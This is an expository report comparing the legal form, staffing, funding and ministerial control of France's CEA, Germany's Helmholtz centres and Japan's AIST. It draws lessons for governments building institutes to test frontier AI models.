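# The French CEA, Germany's Helmholtz centres and Japan's AIST as models of state science capacity

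## The three bodies and the question of keeping expertise in the state

The French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA, after its French name), Germany's Helmholtz Association and Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) are public research organisations. All three have thousands of staff and their own laboratories, and depend heavily on state money. Ministries set their broad tasks, but none is part of a ministry. Between them, they design nuclear warheads, run particle accelerators, study earthquakes and maintain Japan's measurement standards.

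### Buying, borrowing or employing skill

A government that licenses a reactor or orders a weapon has to judge claims made by others, usually by someone who wants it approved. It can't check all of these claims by reading documents. To check how a reactor behaves when a pipe breaks, someone has to run the model or build the test rig, and the people who can do that mostly learned how by building similar things.

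The state can buy this skill by hiring a firm, which is quick and means paying only for the work it orders. But the official who signs the contract has to know what to order and whether the result is good, which takes much the same skill the state was missing. The firm may also work for the company under scrutiny, and whatever its staff learn on the job leaves with them.

A state can borrow expertise by, for example, putting a professor on an advisory committee or taking an engineer from industry for two years. This brings in people who would never apply for a government job, but their careers stay elsewhere, and they tend to leave at about the time they have learned how the ministry works.

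The state can also employ experts itself. It has to pay for salaries and equipment even in years when nobody asks for their advice, and it risks their knowledge becoming outdated, but their experience builds up in one place. It can put them in a ministry, under civil service rules, or in a separate body with its own management. CEA, the Helmholtz centres and AIST are versions of the separate body.

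In practice, the three bodies buy from outside and borrow people as well as employing permanent staff. CEA placed about 109,000 purchase orders in 2025, worth 4.51 billion euros before tax, and purchases have taken more than half its budget for several years, according to its *Rapport financier 2025* (2025). The Helmholtz centres shared 829 professors with universities in 2024, according to Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft's *Zahlen und Fakten 2025* (2025). At AIST, 5,869 of the 12,322 people on site were visitors from companies, universities and elsewhere. Permanent staff plausibly make buying and borrowing safer, since a body with its own reactor engineers has a better chance of telling a good bid from a bad one.

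*State science capacity* is a state's ability to answer technical questions for itself, with people and instruments it can call on at short notice. CEA's *Nos avancées 2024-2025* (2025) gives a good example from the Paris Olympics. Between 4 July and 8 September 2024, about ten people a day from CEA's military division worked alongside bomb-disposal units, looking for radioactive material at 50 Olympic and 25 Paralympic sites. A government would probably struggle to recruit such a team in the month before the opening ceremony.

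The same capacity is sometimes useful for questions that nobody planned for. After the Nord Stream gas pipelines ruptured in 2022, two CEA teams joined an international study of how much methane had escaped. They modelled the leak with Cathare, a program that CEA first developed for nuclear safety. The study's estimate was 465,000 tonnes.

### Legal standing, supervision and money

A body has *legal personality* if it can own property, sign contracts and employ staff in its own name. The Helmholtz Centre for Environmental Research in Leipzig (UFZ) is a limited company with its own number in the local commercial register and 1,241 staff at the end of 2025 (UFZ, *Zahlen, Daten und Fakten*, 2026). A chemist it hires is an employee of the company. An ordinary ministry department has no legal personality, so its contracts are the state's contracts.

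Legal personality doesn't make a body independent, because one or more *supervising ministries* (in French, *tutelle*) usually set its objectives, approve its budget or sit on its board. At CEA, these ministries can block a raise even though the staff work for CEA. A trade union there, CFDT, had been asking for a pay concession since early 2025, and the ministries refused at the board meeting of 24 June 2026, according to *Le NON de trop du CEA* (2026), the union's own account of the dispute.

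*Institutional funding* is recurring public money for a body as a whole. *External revenue* is income beyond that, such as competitive grants, contracts and licences. In 2024 the Helmholtz centres received 3.20 billion euros of institutional funding, about nine tenths of it from the federal government and the rest from the German states. They also raised 2.22 billion in third-party money and had 0.77 billion in special funding. The split matters for expertise because a centre can use institutional funding to employ an engineer before anyone has a project for her, while external revenue is tied to questions set by others.

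CEA's external revenue is mostly public money. In 2025, about two thirds of it came from institutional partners such as the European Union and national funding programmes, and only 32% from industry. The total rose by 287 million euros that year, mostly because of an extra 240 million from a tax on nuclear installations, which the state assigned to a research reactor that CEA is building. The Helmholtz centres look similar. Cooperation with business brought them 201 million euros in 2024, less than a tenth of their third-party funding.

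The last pair of terms concerns who chooses the research question. *Mission research* is research that a state needs done to get a particular result or capability. One example is CEA's new warhead for French submarine missiles. Work began in 2013, the head of the military division approved the design in March 2024 and production started that October. Another is AIST's emergency survey after the 2024 earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula, which AIST (2025) lists among its duties to society. In *open research*, scientists mainly choose the questions and normally publish the results. For example, Anne L'Huillier and Pierre Agostini began their work on attosecond pulses, flashes of laser light lasting billionths of a billionth of a second, at CEA, and shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics for it.

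### CEA, the Helmholtz Association and AIST

Charles de Gaulle, then head of France's provisional government, wanted a national body for the newly discovered nuclear energy, and an ordinance of 18 October 1945 created CEA. The physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie became its high commissioner and Raoul Dautry its first administrator general. CEA now works on low-carbon energy, digital technology, medical technology and defence, drawing on its fundamental research. It has nine centres, five of them military. The *Rapport d’évaluation du CEA* (2025) by Hcéres, France's evaluator of research and higher education, ranks it second in staff among the national research organisations, with 21,763 employees and a budget of 6.1 billion euros for 2023. *An overview of CEA* (Chapelot, 2026) gives a figure of 22,100 employees, and CEA's resources for 2025 came to 6.57 billion euros.

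The Helmholtz Association also began with nuclear research. In 1958 representatives of Germany's young reactor centres formed a committee to compare notes on operation and safety, and they soon discussed salaries and patents as well. Centres for particle physics, aerospace and other fields joined in the following decade. In 1970 the group adopted statutes and a rule for dealing with politicians. Under that rule, as summarised in the Helmholtz Association's *From loose association to community*, the state defines the basic tasks in partnership with the centres, and the centres are responsible for carrying them out. The conflict between scientific autonomy and state direction continued, and it was especially contentious during a deep crisis at the big centres in the 1980s, according to an anniversary volume from the Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft (the association's German name). The group took the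 name Helmholtz in 1995 and became a registered association of legally independent members in 2001. It now has 18 centres working in energy, earth and environment, health, information, matter, and aeronautics, space and transport. In 2024 they had a budget of 6.19 billion euros and, at the end of the year, 47,650 staff.

AIST is the youngest of the three and by far the smallest. According to the World Economic Forum's *National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST)*, Japan created it in 2001 by merging 15 research institutes into one body under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Its oldest part, the Geological Survey of Japan, dates from 1882. AIST also includes the national metrology institute and departments for energy and environment, life science, information technology, materials and chemistry, and electronics and manufacturing. In March 2025 it had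 2,287 researchers and 3,217 contract employees (including postdocs). Its total staff was 6,453, counting administrators and employees of a wholly owned marketing company but not visitors. Revenue for fiscal year 2024 was about 193.4 billion yen, or roughly 1.2 billion euros at 160 yen to the euro.

| | CEA | Helmholtz Association | AIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1945 | 1995, from groupings of 1958 and 1970 | 2001; oldest part 1882 |
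| Structure | One body, nine centres | 18 legally independent centres | One body, 12 regional bases |
| Staff | 22,100 (May 2026) | 47,650 (end of 2024) | 6,453 without visitors (March 2025) |
| Budget | €6.57 billion (2025) | €6.19 billion (2024) | ¥193.4 billion, about €1.2 billion (fiscal 2024) |
| Weapons work in the figures | Yes, about 45% of the budget | Not listed as a field | Not listed as a field |

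These numbers are hard to compare. CEA's budget is slightly larger than that of the whole Helmholtz Association, but in 2025 it included 2.99 billion euros for defence and about 0.8 billion for cleaning up and dismantling old nuclear sites. Without these, Chapelot's breakdown leaves about 2.8 billion euros for civil activities. The state grant covers 97% of the defence money and 37% of the civil money. CEA's staff figure is a headcount that includes doctoral students, whereas its financial report gives 16,950 full-time equivalents on permanent contracts, 12,013 of them civil.

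Helmholtz's 47,650 people work in separately managed centres. Doctoral researchers make up 15% of the headcount. The average centre has about 2,600 staff, and the environmental centre in Leipzig has less than half that. An individual centre is therefore probably the better model for a single institution, with the association serving as a model for coordinating and financing many of them.

AIST's revenue for fiscal 2024 includes 78.5 billion yen of grants for facilities, without which it would be about 115 billion yen. AIST warns that it adds up the group total only for convenience, to give an idea of scale.

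### Why frontier AI raises the question now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government that wants to know what such a model can do has to choose whether to buy expertise, borrow it or employ its own experts. Governments have long faced the same choice for reactors and geology, but the conditions are worse for frontier AI.

The first difficulty is staffing. Few people can train a frontier model, or probe one well enough to find out what it will do under pressure, and many of them work, for high pay, at the companies whose models a government would want to check. Buying the skill can mean buying it from those companies or from firms that depend on them, and borrowing staff can create the same conflict of interest. Employing people directly avoids that conflict, if the state can afford them. CEA's unions waited 18 months for an answer on a pay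 gesture and were refused, which suggests that a state body may struggle to match an AI company's offer.

Permanent jobs help the state keep experts but don't keep their knowledge current, which may be harder in frontier AI. The French warhead took eleven years from the first work to approval, and long-serving staff on steady funding suit a job like that, but an AI model can be out of date within months. Alexandre Bounouh, who directs CEA-List, CEA's digital technology institute, wrote of 2025 that the pace of technological change had never been faster. Directors often make such claims in forewords, but the outside committee behind the Hcéres evaluation seems to have had a related worry. It urged CEA to consider without delay, with help from outside experts, how generative AI would change its research and support work. ChatGPT had come out in the second year of CEA's 2021–2025 contract of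 objectives with the state.

Some of the findings also have to stay secret. If a test shows that a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, publishing the details spreads the danger. Developers will also hesitate to share an unreleased model with people who might leak it. University researchers are awkward partners for such work because their careers depend on publishing. CEA has kept secret and open research in one organisation for decades, and Hcéres left the military side out of its published evaluation. But having the right kind of institution does not guarantee secrecy. After violations in fiscal 2023 of Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which protects trade secrets, AIST tightened its information security and in April 2025 set up a division for research security and integrity.

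Several governments have responded to frontier AI by setting up national institutes that test advanced models and advise the state on them. Whether such an institute can keep good people for decades depends on how the state builds and runs it. The older research bodies offer a comparison on four points: legal form, freedom over pay and posts, control by ministries, and the mix of mission and open research.

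## CEA's legal form and its private-law staff

CEA is an *industrial and commercial public establishment* (EPIC, from the French initials), a public-law body whose staff mostly work under ordinary labour law. Its physicists are salaried employees, like a car maker's engineers, although the state created CEA, provides most of its money and sets its tasks. French law intends this form mainly for public bodies that run something like a business, so it is an odd fit for an organisation that designs warheads and studies attosecond pulses.

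### Three kinds of public establishment

A French public establishment is a legal person that the state or a local authority creates for a particular purpose. It is not free to take up any activity it likes, according to *Établissements publics industriels et commerciaux* (2026), a guide from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In a 1999 case about vehicle tracking at RATP, the Paris transport operator, the court allowed work outside the assigned mission only if it was a normal complement to that mission and directly useful to it.

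An *administrative establishment* (EPA) does work typical of a government office. The Académie des technologies, for example, is an EPA that advises ministers on technology. An EPIC does work comparable to a private firm's. According to guidance from the French Ministère des Finances, the choice between the two depends on the activity and determines which law applies to staff and users.

Scientific and technological establishments (EPSTs), a variant of the administrative establishment, carry out much of France's public research. CNRS, the national centre for scientific research, and Inria, the institute for computer science, are both EPSTs. Under the Research Code (*Code de la recherche*, 2026), the main purpose of an EPST is neither industrial nor commercial. Its accounts follow the rules for administrative establishments, with some adaptations, and its permanent staff are mostly civil servants.

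| | Administrative (EPA) | Scientific and technological (EPST) | Industrial and commercial (EPIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Académie des technologies | CNRS, Inria | CEA, the space agency CNES |
| Main purpose | Administrative public service | Public research | Activity comparable to a private firm's |
| Permanent staff | Mostly under public law | Mostly civil servants | Under the labour code, except the head and any public accountant |
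| Accounts | Public accounting rules | The same rules, adapted | Commercial in style, with or without a public accountant |

If a government founds an EPIC by decree but its work is ordinary administration, a judge can reclassify it. If the founding text doesn't classify the body, judges apply a test from 1956. The body is industrial and commercial only if its purpose resembles a private firm's, most of its money comes from the activity itself, and it works differently from an administration. But if Parliament set the body's status by law, judges have to accept it.

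CEA would probably fail this test, since most of its funding is public. Its status as an EPIC therefore seems to depend on the wording of Parliament's legislation.

### CEA in the Research Code

Article L. 332-1 defines CEA as an establishment of a "scientific, technical and industrial" character, with legal personality and administrative and financial autonomy. It omits the word "commercial", which appears in the equivalent article on CNES. But CEA's article comes under the title on industrial and commercial establishments (EPICs), and under article L. 311-1 a public research establishment must be either industrial and commercial or administrative. Hcéres also calls CEA an EPIC. The unusual wording probably has no practical effect on the status of CEA's staff.

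The same part of the Code sets CEA's field of work. Article L. 332-2 starts from the use of nuclear energy in science, industry and defence, and lets CEA extend some of its research into non-nuclear fields, under conditions that the government sets by regulation. Article R. 332-2 then lists eight missions, which CEA must carry out "in accordance with government directives":

- nuclear research for defence, including weapons, reactors for warships and work against proliferation and nuclear terrorism;
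- other nuclear research, including expert advice to public authorities;
- new energy technologies, particularly where CEA's nuclear skills give it a competitive advantage;
- technology transfer to industry;
- fundamental, applied and technological research in its fields;
- scientific monitoring and help with the national research strategy;
- education and the spread of scientific information;
- following developments abroad in order to inform the government, notably in negotiations.

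The list of CEA's missions doesn't include artificial intelligence or computing. CEA-List's digital research presumably comes under technology transfer and the general research mission. An establishment may not act outside its assigned purpose, but this loose wording lets CEA take up a new technology without waiting for Parliament to amend its statute. It also gives the government considerable room to decide what CEA should work on.

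The list of missions comes from *Décret n° 2016-311* (2016), as printed in the Bulletin officiel des armées. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Décret no 2023-1321 du 27 décembre 2023* (2023) repealed that decree in full and moved the rules into the Code with effect from 1 January 2024. The ministry presented this as a reorganisation that left the law unchanged, which is mostly right for CEA. Articles R. 332-1 to R. 332-3 now cover the supervising ministries, missions and powers; R. 332-4 to R. 332-8 cover the board and management; and R. 332-9 to R. 332-14 cover the state's committees, the scientific council, financial control and inventions.

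In 2016 CEA had to follow government directives "as specified by the Atomic Energy Committee", which the prime minister chairs. The Code no longer has those words, but this probably matters little because the committee still sets CEA's programme under article L. 332-2. The 2016 decree also had an article on the high commissioner, CEA's senior scientific adviser, who had powers under article L. 332-4. The January 2026 edition of the Code, which leaves out repealed provisions, contains neither L. 332-4 nor an article R. 332-11, though the high commissioner still sits on the Atomic Energy Committee.

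CEA can set up subsidiaries in its own name, buy shares in companies, sign international cooperation agreements and build large research facilities, alone or with partners. Its board decides on contracts and shareholdings and can delegate some of these decisions to the administrator general, who runs CEA. When a law makes a body an EPIC, courts presume that contracts for its activities fall under private law. Exceptions include contracts that have terms foreign to ordinary law or that concern policing, regulation or inspection.

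Since a 2020 reform, the government can also authorise CEA by decree to create an internal service with administrative and budgetary autonomy, for work that needs special management. Ministers appoint the service's director, who remains under the administrator general, and the decree can set special rules for state control. A government could use this clause to set up a distinct unit for a new technology without founding another agency. That may be attractive in France, where a 2013 prime minister's circular requires a study of need and impact before the state creates an agency.

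### Working under the labour code

In a 1957 ruling, the Conseil d'État held that all staff of an EPIC except its head and public accountant come under labour law. CEA has no public accountant, so the administrator general would be the only exception. Everyone else, from technician to laboratory director, has an ordinary employment contract. The labour code sets minimum terms on matters such as hours, leave and dismissal. A company-wide agreement, the *convention de travail*, adds rules that management negotiates with the unions.

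Permanent researchers at CNRS, by contrast, normally enter through a competition and join a *corps*, a body of civil servants with common grades and career rules, which the government sets by decree. The 2023 decree absorbed both CEA's statute and a 1983 decree on the common career rules of civil servants in scientific and technological establishments. For CEA, however, the Code leaves the general conditions of recruitment, employment and pay to the board. The ministries still determine how much the board can do with pay and posts, and CFDT's dispute over a raise suggests that they often allow little.

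Staff representation also differs. Before issuing the 2023 decree, the government consulted the staff committees of two research bodies. Ifremer, an ocean research institute with EPIC status, had a *comité social et économique central*, the works council that the labour code prescribes for a company with several sites. IHEST, a small institute for science training, had a *comité social d'administration*, the civil-service equivalent. Unions at an EPIC can sign company agreements with the employer, as in a private firm. CEA's staff elect six of the 18 board members under a 1983 law on the public sector.

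The two systems probably differ most on dismissal. Under the labour code, CEA needs a real and serious reason, either personal or economic, to dismiss someone, and the employee can challenge the dismissal before a labour tribunal. A civil servant's grade is separate from the post, so someone whose post disappears remains a civil servant. In principle, CEA can close a laboratory and make people redundant, but CNRS can hardly do this with its permanent researchers, so it offers recruits more security.

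Private-law employers are still bound by the labour code, which restricts fixed-term jobs, for example. Even the special private-law contract for doctoral students can run for only three years at first and no more than five with renewals, apart from extensions for events such as maternity leave or long illness. An employer who breaks the time limits faces a fine of 3,750 euros, or 7,500 for a repeat offence.

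The gap between the two forms has also narrowed. CNRS and Inria can recruit some researchers on their qualifications and published work instead of through the usual competition, appoint them above the lowest pay step and hire people from outside Europe. Since 2019 they have also been able to hire contract staff for research, including on permanent contracts. Another route is a contract of three to six years that leads to a senior civil-service post, but it needs a ministerial order and can normally account for no more than 20% of recruitment to that corps. A state can therefore hire scientists on contract without an EPIC. The advantage of CEA's form is that it normally hires on contract, so managers don't have to find an exception that fits each recruit.

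Researchers find it harder to move between CEA and the civil service because the two have different employment systems, so Parliament has had to create rules to help them. A CEA researcher can work on contract in a ministry's research service or at CNRS for up to three years, renewable once. A civil-servant researcher can count up to five years at an EPIC towards qualifying for a state pension. CEA can also pay a salary supplement to a researcher on loan from CNRS. The same rule would help any public body borrow scarce specialists, because it could offer them more money without changing civil-service pay scales.

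Anyone who takes a direct part in public research, whatever their contract, has to declare their interests before advising public authorities or Parliament as an expert. The declaration covers links over the previous five years with private bodies whose work falls within the subject of the advice. A CEA engineer who advises a ministry on a reactor design therefore has to disclose recent ties to its manufacturer, just as a CNRS physicist would. Inventions that CEA employees make in the course of their work, however, follow the private model and belong to the employer under the intellectual property code's rule for salaried inventors.

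### Commercial accounts without a public accountant

In ordinary French public finance, a manager orders a payment, and a separate official, the public accountant, checks the order and pays. This protects public money but adds a step to every purchase. CEA has no public accountant. The official business register, in Insee's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2025), classes it as a national industrial or commercial establishment "without a public accountant". Insee attaches no legal value to such notices, but article L. 332-6 supports the classification by allowing CEA to manage its finances and present its accounts according to the rules and customs of commerce.

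CNES is also an EPIC, but it has a public accountant and follows the general decree on public accounting, so EPIC status alone isn't enough to exempt CEA from these requirements. CEA buys so much that the exemption probably saves it a great deal of time, although nobody seems to have measured how much.

CEA must also keep its cash at the Treasury, without interest, apart from money from gifts and bequests, and it needs prior approval for public borrowing. The economy minister appoints the head and three members of a control mission that examines CEA's finances and reports to the supervising ministries and the budget minister.

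Unlike a company, an EPIC has no share capital, so no investor can buy into it. Creditors can't seize its property, and bankruptcy procedures don't apply. These protections give a research body unusual stability, but they have caused trouble with the European Union. In 2010 the European Commission decided that La Poste, the postal service, had enjoyed an unlimited state guarantee simply because it could not go bankrupt, and the EU's Court of Justice agreed in 2014 that this was state aid.

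A later case concerned IFP Énergies nouvelles, an energy research EPIC. In 2020 the EU's General Court accepted that the guarantee gave the establishment an economic advantage with banks, but found that the Commission had not proved an advantage with suppliers and customers. The presumption of an advantage can be rebutted, depending on each establishment's circumstances. Still, the Conseil d'État advises the state to consider this risk before creating any new EPIC.

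### Is CEA a business? The 2022 ruling

French public officials who want to move to a private business may need clearance from HATVP, the authority for transparency in public life. The check is meant to catch conflicts of interest, such as an official taking a job with a firm she used to supervise. For this purpose, the law also treats a public body as a private business if it works in a competitive sector under private-law rules. When an official planned to join CEA, HATVP had to decide whether CEA counted as one. CEA's private-law contracts, its commercial accounts and the word "industrial" in its statute might have suggested that it did.

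HATVP reached the opposite conclusion in its *Délibération n° 2022-436 du 15 novembre 2022* (2022). It noted that CEA's missions serve the general interest and that its money comes mainly from the state budget, exceptional public programmes and public calls for projects. In its research with companies, CEA develops a technology up to the prototype and hands it over to industry, so HATVP did not see this as the commercial exploitation that a private firm would pursue. HATVP found that CEA's purely commercial work, such as studies, advice and services outside research partnerships, was only a small part of the total and inseparable from the rest.

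It concluded that a job at CEA does not count as profit-making work in a private business, and that it had no power to examine the official's move.

The argument from funding looks solid and matches CEA's 2025 accounts. Drawing the line at the prototype is more debatable, because a company that receives a nearly finished technology gets something of commercial value, and CEA can own subsidiaries and shares in firms that take its work to market. The published summary also doesn't discuss CEA's statutory power to trade in nuclear materials. These points would probably not have changed the result, though, because the state pays for so much of CEA's work.

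The ruling did not make CEA an administrative establishment. HATVP was applying a conflict-of-interest rule, and CEA's statute still places its staff under the labour code and keeps its accounts commercial. A state can thus give scientists private-law contracts without making their employer a private business, and an official can join such an employer without the clearance required for a move to industry. HATVP ruled only on a move into CEA, not on what checks should apply when a CEA engineer leaves for a company, where the risk of a conflict of interest is probably greater.

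## The legal forms and joint financing of the Helmholtz centres

France gave CEA a public-law form, but Germany never settled on a single legal form for its large research centres. The Helmholtz Association's statutes, last amended in September 2018, list the legal forms of its 14 founding members (Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft, 2018). Nine are private-law bodies: seven limited companies, one registered association and one foundation. The other five come under public law, but none is an *Anstalt*, a public institution without members and the nearest German equivalent of a French public establishment.

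### Five legal forms

| Legal form | Founding members with this form | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited company (GmbH) | Forschungszentrum Jülich; GSI (heavy ions); UFZ (environment); Helmholtz Munich (health); HZB (materials and energy); HZI (infection); HZG in Geesthacht (materials and coasts) | Shareholders |
| Registered association (e.V.) | German Aerospace Center (DLR) | Members |
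| Public-law foundation | German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ); AWI (polar and marine research); GFZ (geosciences); MDC (molecular medicine) | No owners; a German state sets it up |
| Private-law foundation | DESY (particle accelerators) | No owners; founders endow it under the Civil Code |
| Public-law corporation | Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) | Members, under a state law |

Four more centres have joined since the founding. The Association's climate website, Helmholtz Klima, lists them as CISPA (information security), DZNE (neurodegenerative diseases), GEOMAR in Kiel (ocean research) and HZDR in Dresden.

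Jülich is a limited company. The shareholders of such a company appoint its managing directors, unless the articles of association give that job to a supervisory board, and creditors can claim only the company's own assets. The shareholders of a research company are mostly governments, and their stakes can be worth little. The articles of FIZ Karlsruhe, an information institute outside the Helmholtz Association, set a share capital of 47,840 euros. The federal government holds half and the state of Baden-Württemberg about 30%, while six research and professional societies share the rest. The shares determine who has a vote and have little to do with the institute's funding.

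DLR is a registered association, so it has members instead of shareholders. Under the Civil Code, the members' assembly appoints the board unless the association's statutes give that power to another body. Like a company's shareholders, the members are normally not liable for its debts.

A foundation has no shareholders or members, so nobody can sell it or buy a majority stake. Its charter, or the law governing it, determines who sits on the supervisory board and who appoints the head. DKFZ in Heidelberg is a public-law foundation, and DESY in Hamburg is a private-law one.

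The statutes record a change of legal form for only one founding member, KIT. The Karlsruhe research centre was a limited company until October 2009, when it merged with the city's university to form KIT, a public-law corporation. German universities usually take this form, and state law determines how such a corporation chooses its leaders.

Whether a centre is under private or public law also affects its staff. Employees of a private-law centre elect a works council, as in any company, while those of a public-law centre elect a staff council, as in a government office. A limited company can't appoint civil servants, but a public-law body can if the law gives it that right. German law also lets a state exempt the public-law bodies it supervises from insolvency proceedings, which would bring them close to CEA's position. A centre that is a limited company has no such protection and depends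 on its funders to keep it solvent.

A centre's legal form also determines whether the federal government's code of good corporate management applies automatically. The code covers private-law companies in which the federal government directly holds a majority, according to Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft's *Public Corporate Governance Kodex Bericht* for 2023. The Association isn't one of them, but it reports under the code because it agreed to in a contract with the government.

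### What the funders require of every centre

That contract is typical of German research bodies, because much of the state's control over them comes with its funding. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetzes* (2026), a bill on research pay, describes the terms of institutional funding. The body gets lasting support, usually at least half of it federal. In return, it accepts federal influence, for example through its supervisory board, and broadly follows public-service rules. The responsible federal ministry must also approve its annual budget plan.

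These conditions apply to limited companies and foundations alike. The 2012 Academic Freedom Act, which loosens some of the rules on budgets and pay, also covers all members of the Helmholtz Association, whatever their legal form. The centres share a financial statute too. An agreement on heart research presented to the Schleswig-Holstein state parliament refers to this statute and channels the money through the approved budget plan of MDC, the molecular medicine centre in Berlin. Auditors also have a common list of questions about how Helmholtz centres use their grants, and the audit firm BDO used it when it examined accounts for 2024.

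The centres seem to have recognised early on that legal personality wasn't enough. In the preamble to the Association's statutes, they call more flexible public employment and budget law a necessary condition for the funding system they were about to adopt. The Association's president is also employed on public-service terms. The federal code recommends a first appointment of no more than three years, but the Association appoints its president for five. One of its reasons is that a shorter appointment would make it much harder to find suitable candidates under these conditions.

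A government that founds a limited company to escape public budget rules would therefore probably not escape them unless it also relaxed its grant conditions. The legal form still matters if the government wants co-owners, such as other states or scientific societies, or wants to make the body hard to sell.

### The Association and its members

The Association, whose members are the centres, employs its head office staff, but the centres employ the scientists. Its statutes give it no role in carrying out the members' research. The centres plan, run and check the quality of their own parts of the shared programmes.

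The Association has five organs:

- The *assembly of members* gives each centre one vote. It nominates the president, admits new members and sets the head office's budget.
- The *funders' committee* consists of the federal government and every state that regularly helps to finance a centre. The federal research minister or a deputy chairs it. It sets research-policy guidelines for several years at a time.
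- The *Senate* advises on strategy, commissions outside reviews and recommends to the funders how to support the research programmes.
- The *president* represents the Association and negotiates with centres and funders over the total sum and its division among research fields.
- The *managing director* runs the head office.

Governments occupy or fill 18 of the Senate's 23 seats. Six members are ministers or senior officials from the federal and state governments. Another twelve come from science, business and society, and the funders' committee appoints them after considering the centres' proposals. The Senate elects the president on the centres' nomination, with the votes of the funders who sit there, and the chair of the funders' committee signs the president's contract.

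The Association's president has limited authority over a centre. He or she takes part "in a suitable form" when a centre appoints its head, and should have a standing invitation to its supervisory board, but only as a guest. A centre can leave the Association at the end of any year with twelve months' notice. This right is probably of little practical use, since most institutional funding goes through the centres' shared programmes.

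The Association also acts as a lobby, and its entry in the Lobbyregister des Bundestages (2023) describes its work as representing its members' interests to parliaments and governments. It reported no public grants above 20,000 euros for 2022, but the centres pay for its head office through annual contributions, so it receives public money indirectly.

### How the federal government and the states share the cost

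Under Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, the federal government and the 16 states generally pay for their own tasks. As an exception, Article 91b allows them to agree to fund research of more than regional importance together. Such an agreement needs the consent of all 16 states only if it mainly concerns universities.

On this basis, the governments set up the Joint Science Conference (GWK in German) in 2007. It brings together the federal and state ministers for science and finance. The federal government has 16 votes, which it must cast as a block, and each state has one. A decision needs 29 of the 32 votes, so the federal government and at least 13 states must agree. *Änderung des GWK-Abkommens* (2026), a paper by Bremen's science ministry (Senatorin für Umwelt, Klima und Wissenschaft), describes these rules.

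Further agreements set the shares for each research organisation. For Helmholtz centres, the federal government usually pays 90% and the host state 10%. The ministry approves each centre's budget plan every year, and the federal and state parliaments approve the money in their own budgets. Total joint research funding was due to reach 18.4 billion euros in 2025, according to the Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation's *Gemeinsame Forschungsförderung durch Bund und Länder 2025*.

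A centre with 100 million euros of institutional funding gets 90 million from the federal government and 10 million from its host state. If its mix of income matches the Helmholtz average in 2024, it also raises about 69 million in third-party money and gets 24 million in special funding, for a total budget of about 193 million. The 90 to 10 split doesn't apply to the third-party money, which comes from whoever awards the grant or contract.

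The actual federal share of institutional funding is slightly above 90%. From 2016 the federal government alone paid for the agreed yearly increases, as Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft notes in its annual figures. If a centre received €100 million in 2015, including €10 million from its host state, and its funding grew by 3% a year, it would have received €115.9 million in 2020. The host state would still have paid €10 million, or 8.6%. The federal and state governments agreed to share the increases again from 2021.

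Helmholtz financing is very favourable to the host state. If the same centre belonged to the Leibniz Association, another group of research institutes, the states would have to pay half of the 100 million. All the states together normally cover a quarter of that half, which leaves the host state to pay at least 37.5 million. The host states of HZDR and GEOMAR therefore had much to gain when these centres moved from Leibniz to Helmholtz, in 2011 and 2012 respectively.

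### The yearly increase under the Pact

The *Pact for Research and Innovation*, first concluded in 2005, is an agreement between the federal government and the states to raise funding for the main research organisations every year. The fourth renewal, in GWK's *Neue Ziele für das Wissenschaftssystem* (2019), runs from 2021 to 2030 and provides for an increase of 3% a year. In return, the organisations commit to research-policy goals and report on their progress.

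If the example centre gets the average increase and the 90 to 10 split holds, the payments grow as follows:

| Million euros | Total | Federal government | Host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 100.0 | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| After one increase | 103.0 | 92.7 | 10.3 |
| After ten increases | 134.4 | 121.0 | 13.4 |

An individual centre's funding may grow faster or slower than this, because the Pact increases funding for the Association's centres as a group and the programme-oriented funding system divides it among them.

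The 3% annual increase is also fixed in cash terms. With inflation at 2%, it leaves about 1% real growth. In 2022, when German consumer prices rose by about 7%, it was a real cut of nearly 4%. A centre that spends most of its money on salaries and electricity can shrink even though its budget rises every year.

Governments and research organisations reviewed the Pact for Research and Innovation in 2024 and discussed its second half, from 2026 to 2030, according to the German Research Foundation's *Pakt für Forschung und Innovation Monitoring-Bericht 2025* (2025). The Joint Science Conference has adopted a joint declaration on planning security with a view to 2040, according to bildungsklick's *Gemeinsame Wissenschaftskonferenz verabschiedet Rahmenvereinbarung*.

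### Steady money, slow decisions and regional interests

Supporters of this system say it lets a centre plan ahead. When the governments renewed the Pact in 2019, Otmar Wiestler, then president of the Association, welcomed it, and Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft's *Eine wichtige Weichenstellung für die deutsche Wissenschaft* highlighted the term to 2030 as a source of reliability. Wiestler was speaking for the recipients, but the record so far supports him. In November 2024, about two weeks after the federal coalition collapsed, the GWK (2024) still applied the 3% increase to the Leibniz institutes' running activities for 2025.

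The promise is weaker than a ten-year contract, because a parliament short of money can still refuse the funding. When Baden-Württemberg's government sent the draft agreements to its parliament, it pointed out that all of them depended on the legislatures providing the money (Landesregierung Baden-Württemberg, *Information über Verwaltungsabkommensentwürfe*, 2019).

It is also doubtful how much of the stability comes from having two levels of government. The federal government provides nine tenths of the money, so a ten-year federal commitment could provide most of the same stability by itself. The states mainly make cuts harder politically, since a federal minister who wants to break the agreement has to confront as many as 16 state governments. A state will probably also defend a centre that is a large employer there.

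But a second funder can also fail to pay. The Conference's founding agreement allows termination with two years' notice but doesn't make clear whether this ends one party's membership or the whole agreement. In 2026 officials proposed letting a state leave by itself with three years' notice, with the agreement continuing automatically as long as ten states remained. In exceptional cases, the federal government or other states could temporarily cover a missing share so that an institute in the defaulting state could survive. These proposals suggest that officials considered a state's withdrawal possible. Bremen's government backed them on 30 June 2026, ahead of a ministers' meeting planned for 10 July.

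The same proposals support the complaint that joint decisions are slow. Under the existing rules, if a decision is not unanimous, any single government can refer it to the chancellor and the state premiers within four weeks. A state can also veto joint funding for an institute on its territory. Officials want to require four governments for a referral and cut the time limit to two weeks. A host state that voted no would keep control of its own budget but could no longer stop the others from paying.

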